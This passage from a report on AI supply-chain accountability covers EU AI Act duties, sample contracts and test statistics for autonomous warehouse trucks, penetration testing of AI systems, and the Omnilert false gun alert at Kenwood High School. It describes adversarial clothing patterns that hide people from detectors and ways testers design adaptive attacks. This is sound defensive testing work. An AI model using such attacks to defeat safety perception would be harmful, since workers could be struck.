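- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. If the warehouse had ceiling cameras that counted people, and a manager began using them to rate individual workers, the warehouse could become a provider.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to cooperate with the new one. Since the 2026 amendment, this cooperation explicitly includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Careful suppliers will put this restriction in their terms, so a buyer planning a new use should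 check for it first.

The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that release their work to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the work is a general-purpose model.

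Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the Act leaves the content of the agreement almost entirely open. That allows flexibility, but suppliers who find the obligation uncertain or excessive might refuse to sell to makers of high-risk systems. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties for suppliers. The worry is still plausible for a supplier that earns only a small share of its revenue from medical customers. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would help most where neither side can afford specialist lawyers.

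None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A firm that sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design stays the same. The regulation also allows fines for firms that do not cooperate or that lack a written agreement.

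The regulation also changed the position of the warehouse trucks, because it moved machinery into the part of the Act where only a few articles apply directly, and Article 25 is not one of them. The Act already treated cars this way. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the aim was to spare machine makers the Act's separate technical obligations. The Commission must instead write requirements for high-risk AI into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, covering matters such as robustness, record-keeping and incident reporting. It doesn't have to carry over Article 25. Unless it goes further, the truck maker will have to prove that its trucks are robust without any right under the AI Act to the small firm's help, so it will have to secure that help by contract.

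### Guarantee, measurement and repair

*The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, an essay published by the security research community AI Village but representing only its author's views, proposes a simple contract built around an efficacy guarantee. Because machine learning makes mistakes, the vendor should promise how often the system will be right. The contract should also specify how the parties will measure that rate and how quickly the vendor must repair the system if it falls short.

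Antivirus companies already work roughly like this. They guarantee limits on false alarms and missed detections and commit to response times for critical failures, and outside organisations regularly test their products.

The essay deliberately leaves out attacks on the model and treats adversarial patterns as rare in practice. But a truck that meets its guarantee in ordinary conditions could still fail whenever someone wears a shirt with an adversarial pattern, so a contract for a perception system needs a separate term for attacks. It also needs terms on warnings, access for testing, logs, updates and payment.

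### Sample terms for the warehouse trucks

Suppose the warehouse pays the truck maker 600,000 euros a year for its 40 trucks and their maintenance. Their contract might contain the following terms (all numbers are invented).

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Missed people | In the agreed lighting and at up to 1.5 metres per second, a truck stops in time for at least 99.9% of people in its path. This applies separately to people who are standing, kneeling, partly hidden or wearing hooded suits. |
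| Needless stops | No more than two per truck per eight-hour shift, averaged over a month. |
| Patterned clothing | A truck stops for at least 95% of people wearing any of 20 published patterns. The testing team also designs new patterns to beat the truck, and the warehouse receives the results, but the truck maker guarantees no figure for them. |
| Measurement | The testing team stages 3,000 approaches to a dummy for each group of people, and the truck must stop every time. It repeats the test after any change to the model, threshold or sensors. |
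| Repair | Within four hours of a confirmed breach, the truck maker slows or stops the trucks. It installs a tested repair within 30 days. |
| Notice of weaknesses | The truck maker warns the warehouse within three working days of learning of one. |
| Access for tests | The testing team gets one truck for five days each quarter, can read the confidence scores, and may tell the warehouse what it finds. |
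| Logs | Each truck records its detections, scores, threshold and software version. The warehouse keeps the records for 90 days, or longer after an accident. |
| Updates | The truck maker signs every update digitally, gives 14 days' notice except in emergencies, and installs the updates itself for eight years. |
| Payment | The truck maker pays for repairs and credits the warehouse 150 euros a day for each stopped truck. The warehouse pays if it ran the trucks outside the agreed conditions. |

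The limits on misses and needless stops have to appear together, because a truck maker could meet either one alone by changing the threshold. Raising it prevents needless stops but causes more misses, and lowering it prevents misses but can leave the trucks hardly moving. If no threshold meets both limits, the truck maker has to improve the trucks, perhaps by ordering a better model or adding a sensor.

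The separate figures for each group show dangerous weaknesses that a good average can hide. If the trucks meet people 10,000 times a month and 100 of those people are kneeling, the trucks could miss ten of the kneeling workers, stop for everyone else, and still have stopped for 99.9% of people. In a similar example from AI Village, a product catches 99.995% of all malware but only 99.0% of ransomware, which may matter most to the customer.

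Staged approaches are necessary because nobody can count misses from the logs. If a truck fails to detect a worker and happens to pass half a metre away, it records an empty aisle. AI Village describes the same problem with spam filters, whose makers rely on users' complaints as an imperfect substitute. The nearest equivalent in the warehouse is a near-miss report, and workers will file few if they expect to get in trouble for stepping in front of a truck.

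The guarantee on patterned clothing covers the whole truck so that the truck's maker can choose the cheapest way to comply, which may be a second sensor. The small firm's contract should contain a narrower promise that the firm can keep on its own, such as a detection rate on an agreed set of pictures at a threshold of 0.5.

The deadlines in the two contracts must also fit together. If the small firm has 30 days to deliver a retrained model, the truck maker's own 30 days will be over before the testers start work. Giving the small firm 15 days and the testers ten would leave five for installation. A repair does not have to be a retrained model, since retraining might be impossible in the time. According to AI Village, Codex, an early AI programming tool, suggested insecure code because so much of its training data was insecure. Its engineers saw no workable repair, and for months they ignored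 the researchers who reported the problem. A truck maker in that position could keep the speed limit in place or close some aisles to the trucks, provided the contract counts this as a repair and reduces the warehouse's fee.

The truck maker's lawyers will probably ask for a cap on the credits. Stopping all 40 trucks costs the truck maker 6,000 euros a day, so a cap of 20% of the yearly fee, or 120,000 euros, would run out after 20 days. The last ten days of the repair period would then cost it nothing extra. A cap of 30% would last the full 30 days. With that much money at stake, the truck maker has a reason to dispute whether a breach occurred at all, so the testing team should be the one to confirm it. (The credits settle accounts only between the two firms. An injured worker, who signed nothing, would rely on product liability and other law.)

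### Why buyers rarely get such terms

Guarantees are expensive to maintain, so vendors have good commercial reasons to avoid them. AI Village observes that without an agreed measurement, a vendor can dismiss each mistake as part of the error rate everyone accepted. Guarantees tend to be strictest inside a single company, where, for example, the team behind a spam filter answers to managers who watch its results. They weaken when the vendor sees all the data and each customer sees only its own. A warehouse operator with one unexplained near miss, for instance, can't tell whether fifty other warehouses have had the same.

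Buyers also differ in what they can demand. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to chart relationships among about 9,700 organisations involved in AI. They argue that a few firms that control scarce inputs have power over those that depend on them, because they can set the terms of access. Their map is densest around the large model developers and omits private deals, so it provides little evidence about firms that sell person detectors. But the same reasoning should apply to a truck maker that can find only one supplier with a suitable model, and to a warehouse that rents three trucks from a manufacturer with thousands of customers.

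A law can make a weak buyer's position worse. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe a New York City law that requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias but places no obligations on the vendors, who can cite trade secrets and decline to take part. In research they cite, only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Some of the others may have ignored the law or decided that it didn't cover them, so the figure doesn't measure how often vendors refused. A warehouse that accepted a legal duty to test its trucks without a contractual right to test them would be in much the same position as an employer whose vendor declines to take part in an audit.

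The warehouse with three trucks won't get a test with 12,000 staged approaches to a dummy. It should first ask for the terms that cost the truck maker least, such as prompt warnings and copies of test reports already prepared for larger customers. Several small warehouses could also negotiate together, perhaps through a trade association, and share the cost of a tester.

### Beyond the direct partner

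Even a strong buyer usually negotiates only with its direct supplier. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a party can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". The warehouse deals with the truck maker and may never learn the small firm's name. The small firm knows the agency that labels its pictures, but may not know who does the labelling or which warehouses use the finished model. Control is just as fragmented, and *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) warns that a party may be unable to predict how its changes will interact with everyone else's.

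*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a firm that uses AI may not know about a risk further up the supply chain. The paper is about AI agents in regulated businesses, but the reasons also apply to trucks, and each needs a different remedy.

A supplier may know about the risk and keep it confidential. To prevent this, the truck maker should require the small firm to disclose known risks, and the small firm should require the same of the labelling agency. Confidentiality clauses in all these contracts need an exception for dangerous weaknesses, so that no firm is required by one contract to disclose a weakness that another contract requires it to keep secret.

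A duty to disclose doesn't help when the supplier doesn't know that it has created a risk. The small firm can't warn anyone that orange vests were mislabelled if it never noticed the mistake. So the truck maker also needs the right to have somebody else examine the training records or test the model with different pictures.

Other risks arise only when the parts are combined. For example, a camera and a lidar may each work properly, but the truck may respond badly when their readings conflict. No supplier could have disclosed this risk, so the contracts have to require a test of the complete truck, with help from each supplier.

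Long chains also delay warnings. If the labelling agency, the small firm and the truck maker each have three working days to pass on bad news, the warehouse may wait nine working days to hear about a poisoned set of pictures. The small firm could warn the warehouses directly, but the truck maker may not want to give a supplier its customer list. The truck maker could instead set up an email address that automatically forwards the small firm's security warnings to every warehouse. The small firm would then never see the list, and nobody at the truck maker would have to remember to forward the warnings.

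## Dividing the testing between author, tester and buyer

Somebody has to find a weakness before anyone can warn the warehouse about it. The small firm, the testing team and the warehouse can each find failures that the others would miss. The small firm has the model but no truck. The testing team has a truck but can't test it in the warehouse's aisles. The warehouse can, but it can't see inside the truck or the model.

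### What each party can test

| Party | Test | Access needed | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm (model author) | Run the model on held-out pictures, which it kept out of training, and on known attacks | The model, labelled pictures, published patterns | Whether a truck stops, or how the model handles situations missing from all the firm's pictures |
| Testing team (independent tester) | Attack a complete truck | A truck, its confidence scores, details of its defences, permission to interfere with its sensors | How the truck behaves in a particular building, or under attacks that nobody tried |
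| Warehouse (buyer) | Send trucks towards dummies in its own aisles, lighting and workwear | Empty aisles for a few hours, dummies, a list of the truck's settings | Rare failures, or what a skilled attacker could do |

Held-out pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures. If the small firm photographed hardly anyone kneeling, both sets have the same gap, and the model can still score well.

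For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies involved in autonomous driving. One said that a model can also behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for a vehicle's limited computer. The small firm should therefore test the converted version, and the truck maker has to lend it the computer for this.

Even then, results for a model may not predict how the finished product will perform. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published attacks on traffic-sign detectors to account for the memory they had found in commercial cars. Some rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less. But one attack with a reported success rate below 20% on unfamiliar detectors worked every time against one function of a real car.

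Some software qualities can be tested only on the complete system. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, sorted 80 groups of qualities by where engineers can test them. They judged that 44 groups were testable on the machine-learning component and ten only on the whole system. An example of a quality that needs the whole system is whether a program can share a computer with other programs without harming them. The small firm can't test that alone, but it can test whether its detector responds within a time limit if the truck maker tells it the limit.

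The testing team needs to know how the truck's defences work so that it can design adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues found that one patch defence, PAD, resisted adaptive attacks well, while another, SAC, was easy to bypass. A tester who guesses how a filter works might approve one that a better-informed attacker could beat. Preparation also takes time. An interviewee at a testing company told Song and colleagues that engineers may have to fit a vehicle with cameras, recorders and equipment for reading its internal signals before a test can begin.

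The warehouse's test can be small and still useful. If trucks miss kneeling people a quarter of the time in the cold store, 12 approaches to a kneeling dummy have a 97% chance of producing at least one miss. Practitioners in the same interviews, none of whom was a buyer, said that lighting and shadows were costly or difficult to reproduce in simulation, which indirectly supports testing on site. A school could test a gun detector similarly by carrying a replica past its own cameras when the building is empty and the police know about the test. It should also cancel one of the resulting alerts and check that everybody notices the cancellation.

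### Who tests the whole system in practice

Many companies have not decided who tests the finished product. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations that were building products with machine learning. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and about half of the participants worked mainly on machine learning. The researchers deliberately recruited mostly outside the largest technology companies. They sent a draft to the participants, and the ten who commented generally agreed with it.

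The team that built a model almost always measured its accuracy on stored data. But members of model teams often said they took no responsibility for the product's quality, and that their work ended when they delivered a model evaluated for accuracy. They had some excuse, since the requirements they received rarely covered anything besides accuracy and data security. In several organisations, the product team had no plan for testing the whole system either, or only improvised tests. Some established software companies gave the job to an existing quality assurance team that had no process for testing machine-learning products and no experience of it.

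The researchers interviewed few managers and no clients, and in several organisations they heard from only one person. The study is good evidence that this gap occurs and explains how it arises, but can't show how common it is.

Later studies partly confirm the finding. Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners in August and September 2025 about the properties they tested. Accuracy and related measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers, and no other property exceeded about 6%. But the question asked what people tested or should test, so the answers mix actual practice with views about what should be tested. Grace Lewis worked on both the earlier study and this survey, so the survey is a less independent confirmation.

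*The Product Beyond the Model* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite gap in 30 open-source products. Of these, 23 had ordinary software tests, eight had tests of the model, and two had checks of the data. Most of the main contributors whose background the researchers could identify were software engineers, which suggests that teams tend to test the parts they understand best.

The interviews by Song and colleagues suggest that companies working on autonomous driving are better organised. Eight of the nine practitioners described testing in stages, from the model or software through to hardware and complete vehicles. They struggled to decide when they had tested enough, and none reported an established way to tell whether their scenarios covered enough situations. However, six of the nine companies had more than 10,000 employees, and the researchers found seven of the interviewees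 through their own contacts. A small truck maker may have more in common with the organisations in the 2021 study.

Nahar and Lewis recommend making the product team responsible for testing the whole system. In the warehouse example, that means the truck maker has to arrange and pay for the test, even though the separate testing team carries it out.

### How many clean trials are enough

For accidents, arithmetic can at least tell the parties how many trials a claim requires. Suppose that each trial has the same probability $p$ of failure, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

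$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a truck stops in all 300 trials, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. To claim a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, they need 3,000 trials without a failure, so the sample contract requires 3,000 approaches for each group of people.

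One miss in 3,000 raises the upper bound to about 0.16%. To support the original claim with one miss, the testers would need about 4,750 approaches in total. They have to choose the longer test in advance, because adding trials after a disappointing result invalidates the calculation.

A clean run is also a demanding standard for the truck maker. A truck that misses 0.05% of people has half the miss rate the guarantee allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 approaches without a miss. To have a 90% chance, it could miss no more than about one person in 28,500. The truck maker might reasonably ask for a longer test that allows a few misses.

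The contract covers four groups, for a total of 12,000 approaches. At two minutes each, they would take 400 hours, or ten eight-hour days with five trucks. The contract provides one truck for five days each quarter, which is enough for experimenting with attacks but far too little for this test. The truck maker therefore has to supply the other trucks separately.

The trials must also be independent and resemble ordinary use. If testers repeat each of 30 arrangements 100 times, and the truck always reacts the same way to the same arrangement, the 3,000 approaches are equivalent to 30 trials, which support only "below 10%". It would be better to choose the aisle, lighting, posture, clothing and speed at random from the conditions in which the trucks will work.

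By the same reasoning, a few failed attempts at an attack are weak evidence that the truck resists it. If the testers try a pattern three times and it never hides anyone, the result is still compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, even if the tries were independent. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials.)

### Why an attacker changes the calculation

The 3/n rule holds only if the conditions in use resemble those in the test, and an attacker will look for conditions that don't. Suppose a printed pattern always hides its wearer from the trucks, and one worker in 100,000 wears something like it by chance. A test with 3,000 randomly chosen outfits has a 3% chance of including it, so the truck will probably pass, and the testers can honestly claim a failure rate below 0.1%. But if the colleague with a grudge sticks the pattern on someone's vest, the truck will fail to detect that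 person every time.

An attacker can also keep trying. The sample contract requires trucks to stop for 95% of people wearing published patterns. If trucks approach a worker in a vest with one of these patterns 20 times during a shift, and each approach has an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss is 64%.

A security test therefore has to begin with a description of the attacker. For the warehouse, the attacker might be an employee who can print patterns, watch the trucks and read published research, but can't open a truck or alter its software. The testers then design adaptive attacks against the complete truck, including its filter and second sensor. To save time, they may give themselves more knowledge than this attacker would have, but they should say so in the report.

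Both firms should also agree on a fixed amount of testing, say 15 working days and 500 approaches. Otherwise the truck maker could end the test before the testers found anything, or the testers could continue until an attack succeeded, and nobody could fairly compare the result with another truck's. If no attack succeeds, the testers have learned roughly how much effort is not enough for a team with their skills, but they can't calculate from this the probability that the next attacker will fail.

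### A penetration test of the trucks

In ordinary computer security, a penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, extend the term to attacks in which nobody breaks in. A tester succeeds by showing that an attacker with stated abilities can make the AI behave in a way that defeats the system's purpose. An attack using a patterned vest would qualify, although it leaves the truck's software untouched.

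The proposal has six steps, which would look like this in the warehouse:

1. Define the objective. The truck must not hit a person.
2. Map the behaviour that affects the objective, from the detection and the rule for combining sensors to the brakes.
3. Identify what the attacker can influence, such as vests, mirrors and lenses.
4. Decide what counts as failure, for instance coming within half a metre of a dummy without braking.
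5. Run the attacks, repeating each one because the results may vary.
6. Report the attacker's abilities, the method, the number of trials, the success rate, the software version, the consequences and possible repairs.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues first run their example system, an imagined assistant for security analysts, without the attack. The truck needs the same check, because if it also misses a dummy in a plain vest, the testers can't attribute the failure to the pattern.

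A test can have five outcomes. The testers may confirm an attack, or find one that works only under certain conditions, such as a threshold of 0.6. They may find that a pattern lowers the model's score but the truck still stops. They may discover an ordinary failure that no attacker caused, or observe no successful attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn that the absence of a successful attack doesn't establish that the system is secure. They also suggest that ordinary failures may belong to quality assurance rather than penetration testing. That division is sensible only if the quality team hears about those failures, so the contract should require the testers to report every missed dummy, with or without a pattern.

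Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no experiment with their method and do not say how many trials are enough. Their list of minimum evidence also has no entry for attacks the testers left out, so the warehouse should ask for one. A sentence such as "we did not test mirrors, wet floors or altered updates" would show its managers what a clean result does not cover.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues expect a testing team to need knowledge of conventional security, machine learning and the place where the system operates. An ordinary quality assurance team like those in the 2021 interviews would probably lack at least the machine learning knowledge. The team also needs written permission for each kind of interference, since a tester who covers a lens or points a laser at a truck could cause an accident.

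### What the tester answers for

A tester is responsible for the method and for reporting honestly. It has to carry out the trials it describes, disclose every failure, and say what it lacked the time, access or skill to try.

The truck maker and the warehouse should decide whether to deploy the trucks, after hearing from the workers. The testing team can establish that the trucks miss fewer than 0.1% of kneeling people, but that failure rate doesn't determine how much danger is acceptable. One practitioner interviewed by Song and colleagues found it difficult to decide what is "safe enough" even with a structured safety argument, and noted that the decision may involve ethical, legal and organisational judgment.

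If the team reports a pattern that hides people at a threshold of 0.6, and the truck maker ships that setting anyway and a truck hits a worker, the team has still done its job. It would share the blame if it had tried only old patterns and called them adaptive attacks, because the truck maker would have relied on a false description. A tester that writes "safe to deploy" also goes beyond its evidence and becomes partly responsible for the decision.

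A successful attack after a clean report doesn't prove that the testers were careless. Investigators should compare the attack with the attacker, budget and exclusions stated in the report. If the attacker used a mirror and the report listed mirrors as untested, the parties who accepted the report have to explain why they accepted that gap.

### Testers paid by the vendor

The truck maker may hire the testing team, which may hope for more work from it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe the usual trade-off between insiders, who may have a conflict of interest, and outsiders, who may lack access to critical information. They favour outsiders, meaning people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. But a tester can meet this definition and still depend on the vendor for income. Kim and colleagues tried their method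 on a document-tagging tool and a housing-assistance tool and consulted six experts, with encouraging results. They did not measure whether payment affects what a tester reports.

A vendor can mislead a buyer even if every test is run honestly. A truck that misses 0.1% of people has a 5% chance of completing a test of 3,000 approaches without a miss. If the truck maker commissions ten such tests, the chance that at least one has no misses rises to 40%, and it could show the warehouse only that one. The testers should therefore register each test with the warehouse before it starts and send the full result to both firms. The truck maker can correct factual errors, but it shouldn't be able to remove findings or withhold the fee because of them.

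Having the warehouse pay the testers would not make them neutral, because the warehouse may profit from a failed test. Under the sample contract, it receives credits for stopped trucks after the testing team confirms a breach. The two firms could choose the testers together, split the fee and agree that neither can dismiss them before the contract ends.

### Retesting after an update

A test result applies to the version the testers had. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on perception for vehicles. They describe a backlog of checks that builds up when software updates arrive faster than firms can recertify the software. New sensors create a similar problem, because engineers have to recalibrate the models that combine the sensors' data, and the system becomes less reliable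 when they postpone this.

Automation would help, but many firms have had little of it. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from early 2022 in which about 71% of practitioners said their organisations had no MLOps practices, such as automated retraining and deployment of models. That share may well have fallen since.

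The sample contract requires the full test after any change to the model, threshold or sensors. If the truck maker changed the model every month, five trucks would spend ten working days a month driving at test dummies. The maker will probably combine several changes into one update, which is reasonable unless one of them fixes a dangerous weakness. In that case, the warehouse could limit the trucks' speed until the testers finish.

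Before any physical test, the small firm can run the old and new models on the same stored recordings and compare their mistakes. This may take only a few hours and could catch a bad update early, but it can't show whether the truck brakes in time. A security patch that doesn't change the perception system needs only a short check that the detector still runs at its normal speed and the brakes still respond.

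The testers also have to design new attacks for each new model. A pattern made for the old model may fail only because it doesn't fit the new one, which makes the update look like a security improvement even if a new pattern would work just as well. The old patterns are still worth running, because if one starts working again, the update has undone an earlier repair.

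## What the customer has to do once the system runs

After the testers approve an update, somebody at the warehouse has to take each truck out of service so the truck maker can install it. If a manager keeps three trucks running through a busy week, those three still have the weakness the update fixes. Much of the work after delivery consists of small decisions like this about one building and its staff, which often only the customer can make.

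### Running the system day to day

A school that buys a gun detector decides where its cameras point, even if it uses the cameras it already has. If a picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 20 metres of a cafeteria, a handgun 20 centimetres long takes up about 19 pixels. At a doorway where the picture covers five metres, the same gun takes up about 77. The vendor should say how many pixels its model needs, but only the school can position the cameras to provide them. Someone also has to compare each camera's view with a reference picture from time to time, because people hang banners in front of cameras and knock them out of position with ladders.

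A customer that accepts the default threshold is also making a choice, often without knowing the tradeoff. To measure it, the school could run the detector for two weeks with alerts going only to a log, and walk a replica gun past the cameras 20 times while the building is empty. To use invented numbers, a threshold of 0.5 might produce 40 false alerts and catch the replica 19 times, while 0.7 might produce 12 false alerts and catch it 15 times. The school could then decide how many missed guns it would risk to get fewer false alerts. The warehouse can't change the locked threshold on its trucks, but it can avoid pressing the truck maker to raise it whenever a truck stops for a coat.

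Everyone who receives alerts needs training, including people who aren't supposed to act on them. The customer should record who attended and train new staff when they arrive. It also has to report failures to the vendor, which may never hear of them otherwise. According to Matthews, Omnilert says more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its software, so if one district reports a confusing message, the vendor could warn the other 49.

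Finally, somebody on every shift must be able to switch the system off without asking permission. This can be a hard decision because switching off has its own risks. If the warehouse stops all 40 trucks, it has to bring in forklift drivers, and forklifts also hit people. A school can switch off a gun detector in a minute, but administrators fear that a shooting might follow. The decision is easier if the customer agrees in advance on the conditions for switching off and on partial measures, such as restricting alerts to the trained reviewers until the school has repaired a faulty procedure.

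### Why the work shifts towards customers

A programmer can often fix a mistake in ordinary software by correcting a few lines and sending every customer the same patch. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that this rarely works for machine learning. Training data shapes a model's behaviour, so there may be no faulty line to correct.

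Partial repairs exist, but they have serious drawbacks. In one competition to make image classifiers harder to fool, the winning entry needed additional training on over a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attacks still worked more than half the time. A repair can also create a different weakness. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image but makes it easier for them to add a fake one. The equivalent for a gun detector would be missing fewer disguised guns but raising more false alarms. Some models also adapt to each customer, so the vendor can't be sure that a repair tested on the original works on every copy.

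Vendors will leave some weaknesses in place, and Lohn and Hoffman expect the work of limiting the damage to shift from vendors to users. They compare these users to Britain's National Health Service, which the WannaCry attack hit especially hard in 2017 because the service still relied on old Windows XP systems with no available patch.

The brief dates from March 2022, but later results, including the patterned clothes that beat nine defended detectors, mostly support its point about repairs. Its argument about cost is weaker for perception systems. Lohn and Hoffman mention that OpenAI chose not to spend an estimated $4.6 million retraining its language model GPT-3 to remove a bug. A person detector is far smaller, so the small firm would have less reason to avoid retraining because of cost.

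One objection to relying on users is that they have the least knowledge and the least power. The warehouse can't inspect the training pictures or retrain the model, and it may be the last to hear about a weakness. Lohn and Hoffman concede much of this, saying that users will need help and that people who discover flaws should inform users as well as vendors. They also warn about a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design". Applied to machine learning, that policy could leave many users unaware of their risks.

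The shift could happen as they forecast and still be unfair, and customers could still have some duties even if the reply is right. If the warehouse knows the least, the truck maker should warn it and give it a practical way to act on the warning. But the truck maker can't keep mirrors out of the warehouse's aisles, however much it knows.

"Users" also covers people with very different amounts of power. A school district with a contract worth millions of dollars can demand test results and refuse to renew, but a principal with a phone can't, and a student has even less say. When a vendor leaves work to its users, the district may pass that work, and the blame if it goes wrong, to whoever happens to receive the message.

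### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools introduced Omnilert's software in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by the spring of 2024. The Baltimore Banner reports that the three-year contract is worth $2.6 million and ends in 2027.

On the evening of October 20, 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. The software flagged something in Taki Allen's hand, and the students allege it put the probability that the object was a gun at 90%. The students say the software mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. An Omnilert spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like one. The state's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the movement and angle of Allen's hand, which held an item that extended slightly beyond the fingers. These explanations are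 compatible, since a shiny bag in a hand held at that angle could look more like a gun than the bag or the hand would alone.

Omnilert's reviewers forwarded the alert, and the district's reviewers cancelled it by 7:06 p.m. The principal missed the cancellation, tried to contact the safety staff and, at 7:17, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. According to *Omnilert*, a case summary by the students' lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active. The officer called the local precinct because it was after school hours.

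The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The rest is the students' account, as Simpson summarises it. Officers, several with guns drawn, ordered all four students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. After they found no weapon, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the students for not running away.

In November 2025, the inspector general reported the overlooked cancellation and the missing attendance logs, and also found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and given no individual training. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds the finding that the district loses control over alerts once the police are involved. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training school executives and police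 twice a year, and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everybody sees an alert in the same format.

The inspector general found no racial bias, noting that the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race. But such software can still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people, for instance if a dark object is harder to distinguish from a dark hand in poor light. To check for this, somebody would have to compare the rates of false alerts for different groups of students, and the district is well placed to do so because it receives the alerts. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the police if the students had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

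The students sued on November 17, 2026. They allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures to prevent an armed response to a false alert, and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using the software, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

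*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district says it had a protocol, and the safety officials cancelled the alert as that protocol describes. The students also allege that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives, but this seems to count every alert that didn't require the police. The claim that the cancellation didn't reach the people who needed it is much better supported, because the inspector general found the same thing.

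Omnilert's known defence, that its system operated as designed, dates from before the lawsuit. The district said that the inspector general's report affirmed its internal review, and that it would adopt the recommendations. The plan it announced in October 2025 consisted mainly of reminders, training and counselling, and it retrained all administrators that November. These measures may help, but unlike a message that visibly changes to "cancelled", they rely on a principal remembering the training during what looks like an emergency.

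### Where the chain could have stopped

| Point in the chain | Who controlled it | What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the object | Omnilert, and the district if it could change the threshold | An alert, allegedly with a 90% score | A threshold above 90%, which might also miss real guns |
| Vendor's review | Omnilert's monitoring staff | They forwarded the alert | Rejecting the image |
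| District's review | Two safety officials and a police representative | They cancelled the alert by 7:06 | This step worked |
| Notice of the cancellation | The district, which chose how staff received alerts, and Omnilert, if it designed the messages | The principal overlooked it | Replacing the original picture with the word "cancelled" |
| Report to the resource officer | Principal | The principal reported the alert at 7:17 | Waiting for an answer from the safety staff |
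| Call to the precinct | School resource officer | The officer passed on the report | Checking the alert's status |
| Sending officers | Police department | Officers went to a report of a person with a weapon | Contacting the police representative who had helped to cancel the alert |
| Meeting the students | Officers at the scene | They allegedly handcuffed and searched all four | Judging the evidence for themselves before using force |

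Five of the eight points come after the cancellation. For the 17 minutes between the cancellation and the first officer's arrival, the correct answer was already in the system, and a phone call to the right person would have been enough. The police department's position is the strangest, because its own representative had helped cancel the alert before its officers responded to it. The officers at the scene had the hardest job, because they had been told about a weapon but apparently not about the cancellation.

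### Seven hundred false alerts a year

The district says that the software uses more than 7,000 cameras. Suppose that each camera causes one false alert every ten years, counting only those that Omnilert's reviewers forward. The rate is invented, and a vendor could fairly describe it as low. The district's staff would still receive

$$7{,}000\times\frac{1}{10}=700\ \text{false alerts a year}\approx 1.9\ \text{a day}$$

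The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, which would mean 950 false alerts a year. The real figure may be higher, since the district's staff received thousands of alerts in about two years and fewer than 1% required the police. Omnilert's reviewers would have far more to check. If they filter out 96% of what the software flags, as the inspector general found, they would check about 17,500 objects a year from this one district, or 48 a day, to leave 700 alerts a year.

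Checking alerts takes little time. If three people spend two minutes on each alert, as at Kenwood, they need a total of 70 working hours a year. Keeping one person ready to respond day and night costs much more, because it takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees who each work 1,700 hours. The district could save money by covering only the school day, but on that schedule nobody would have been on duty to cancel the Kenwood alert at 7:05 p.m.

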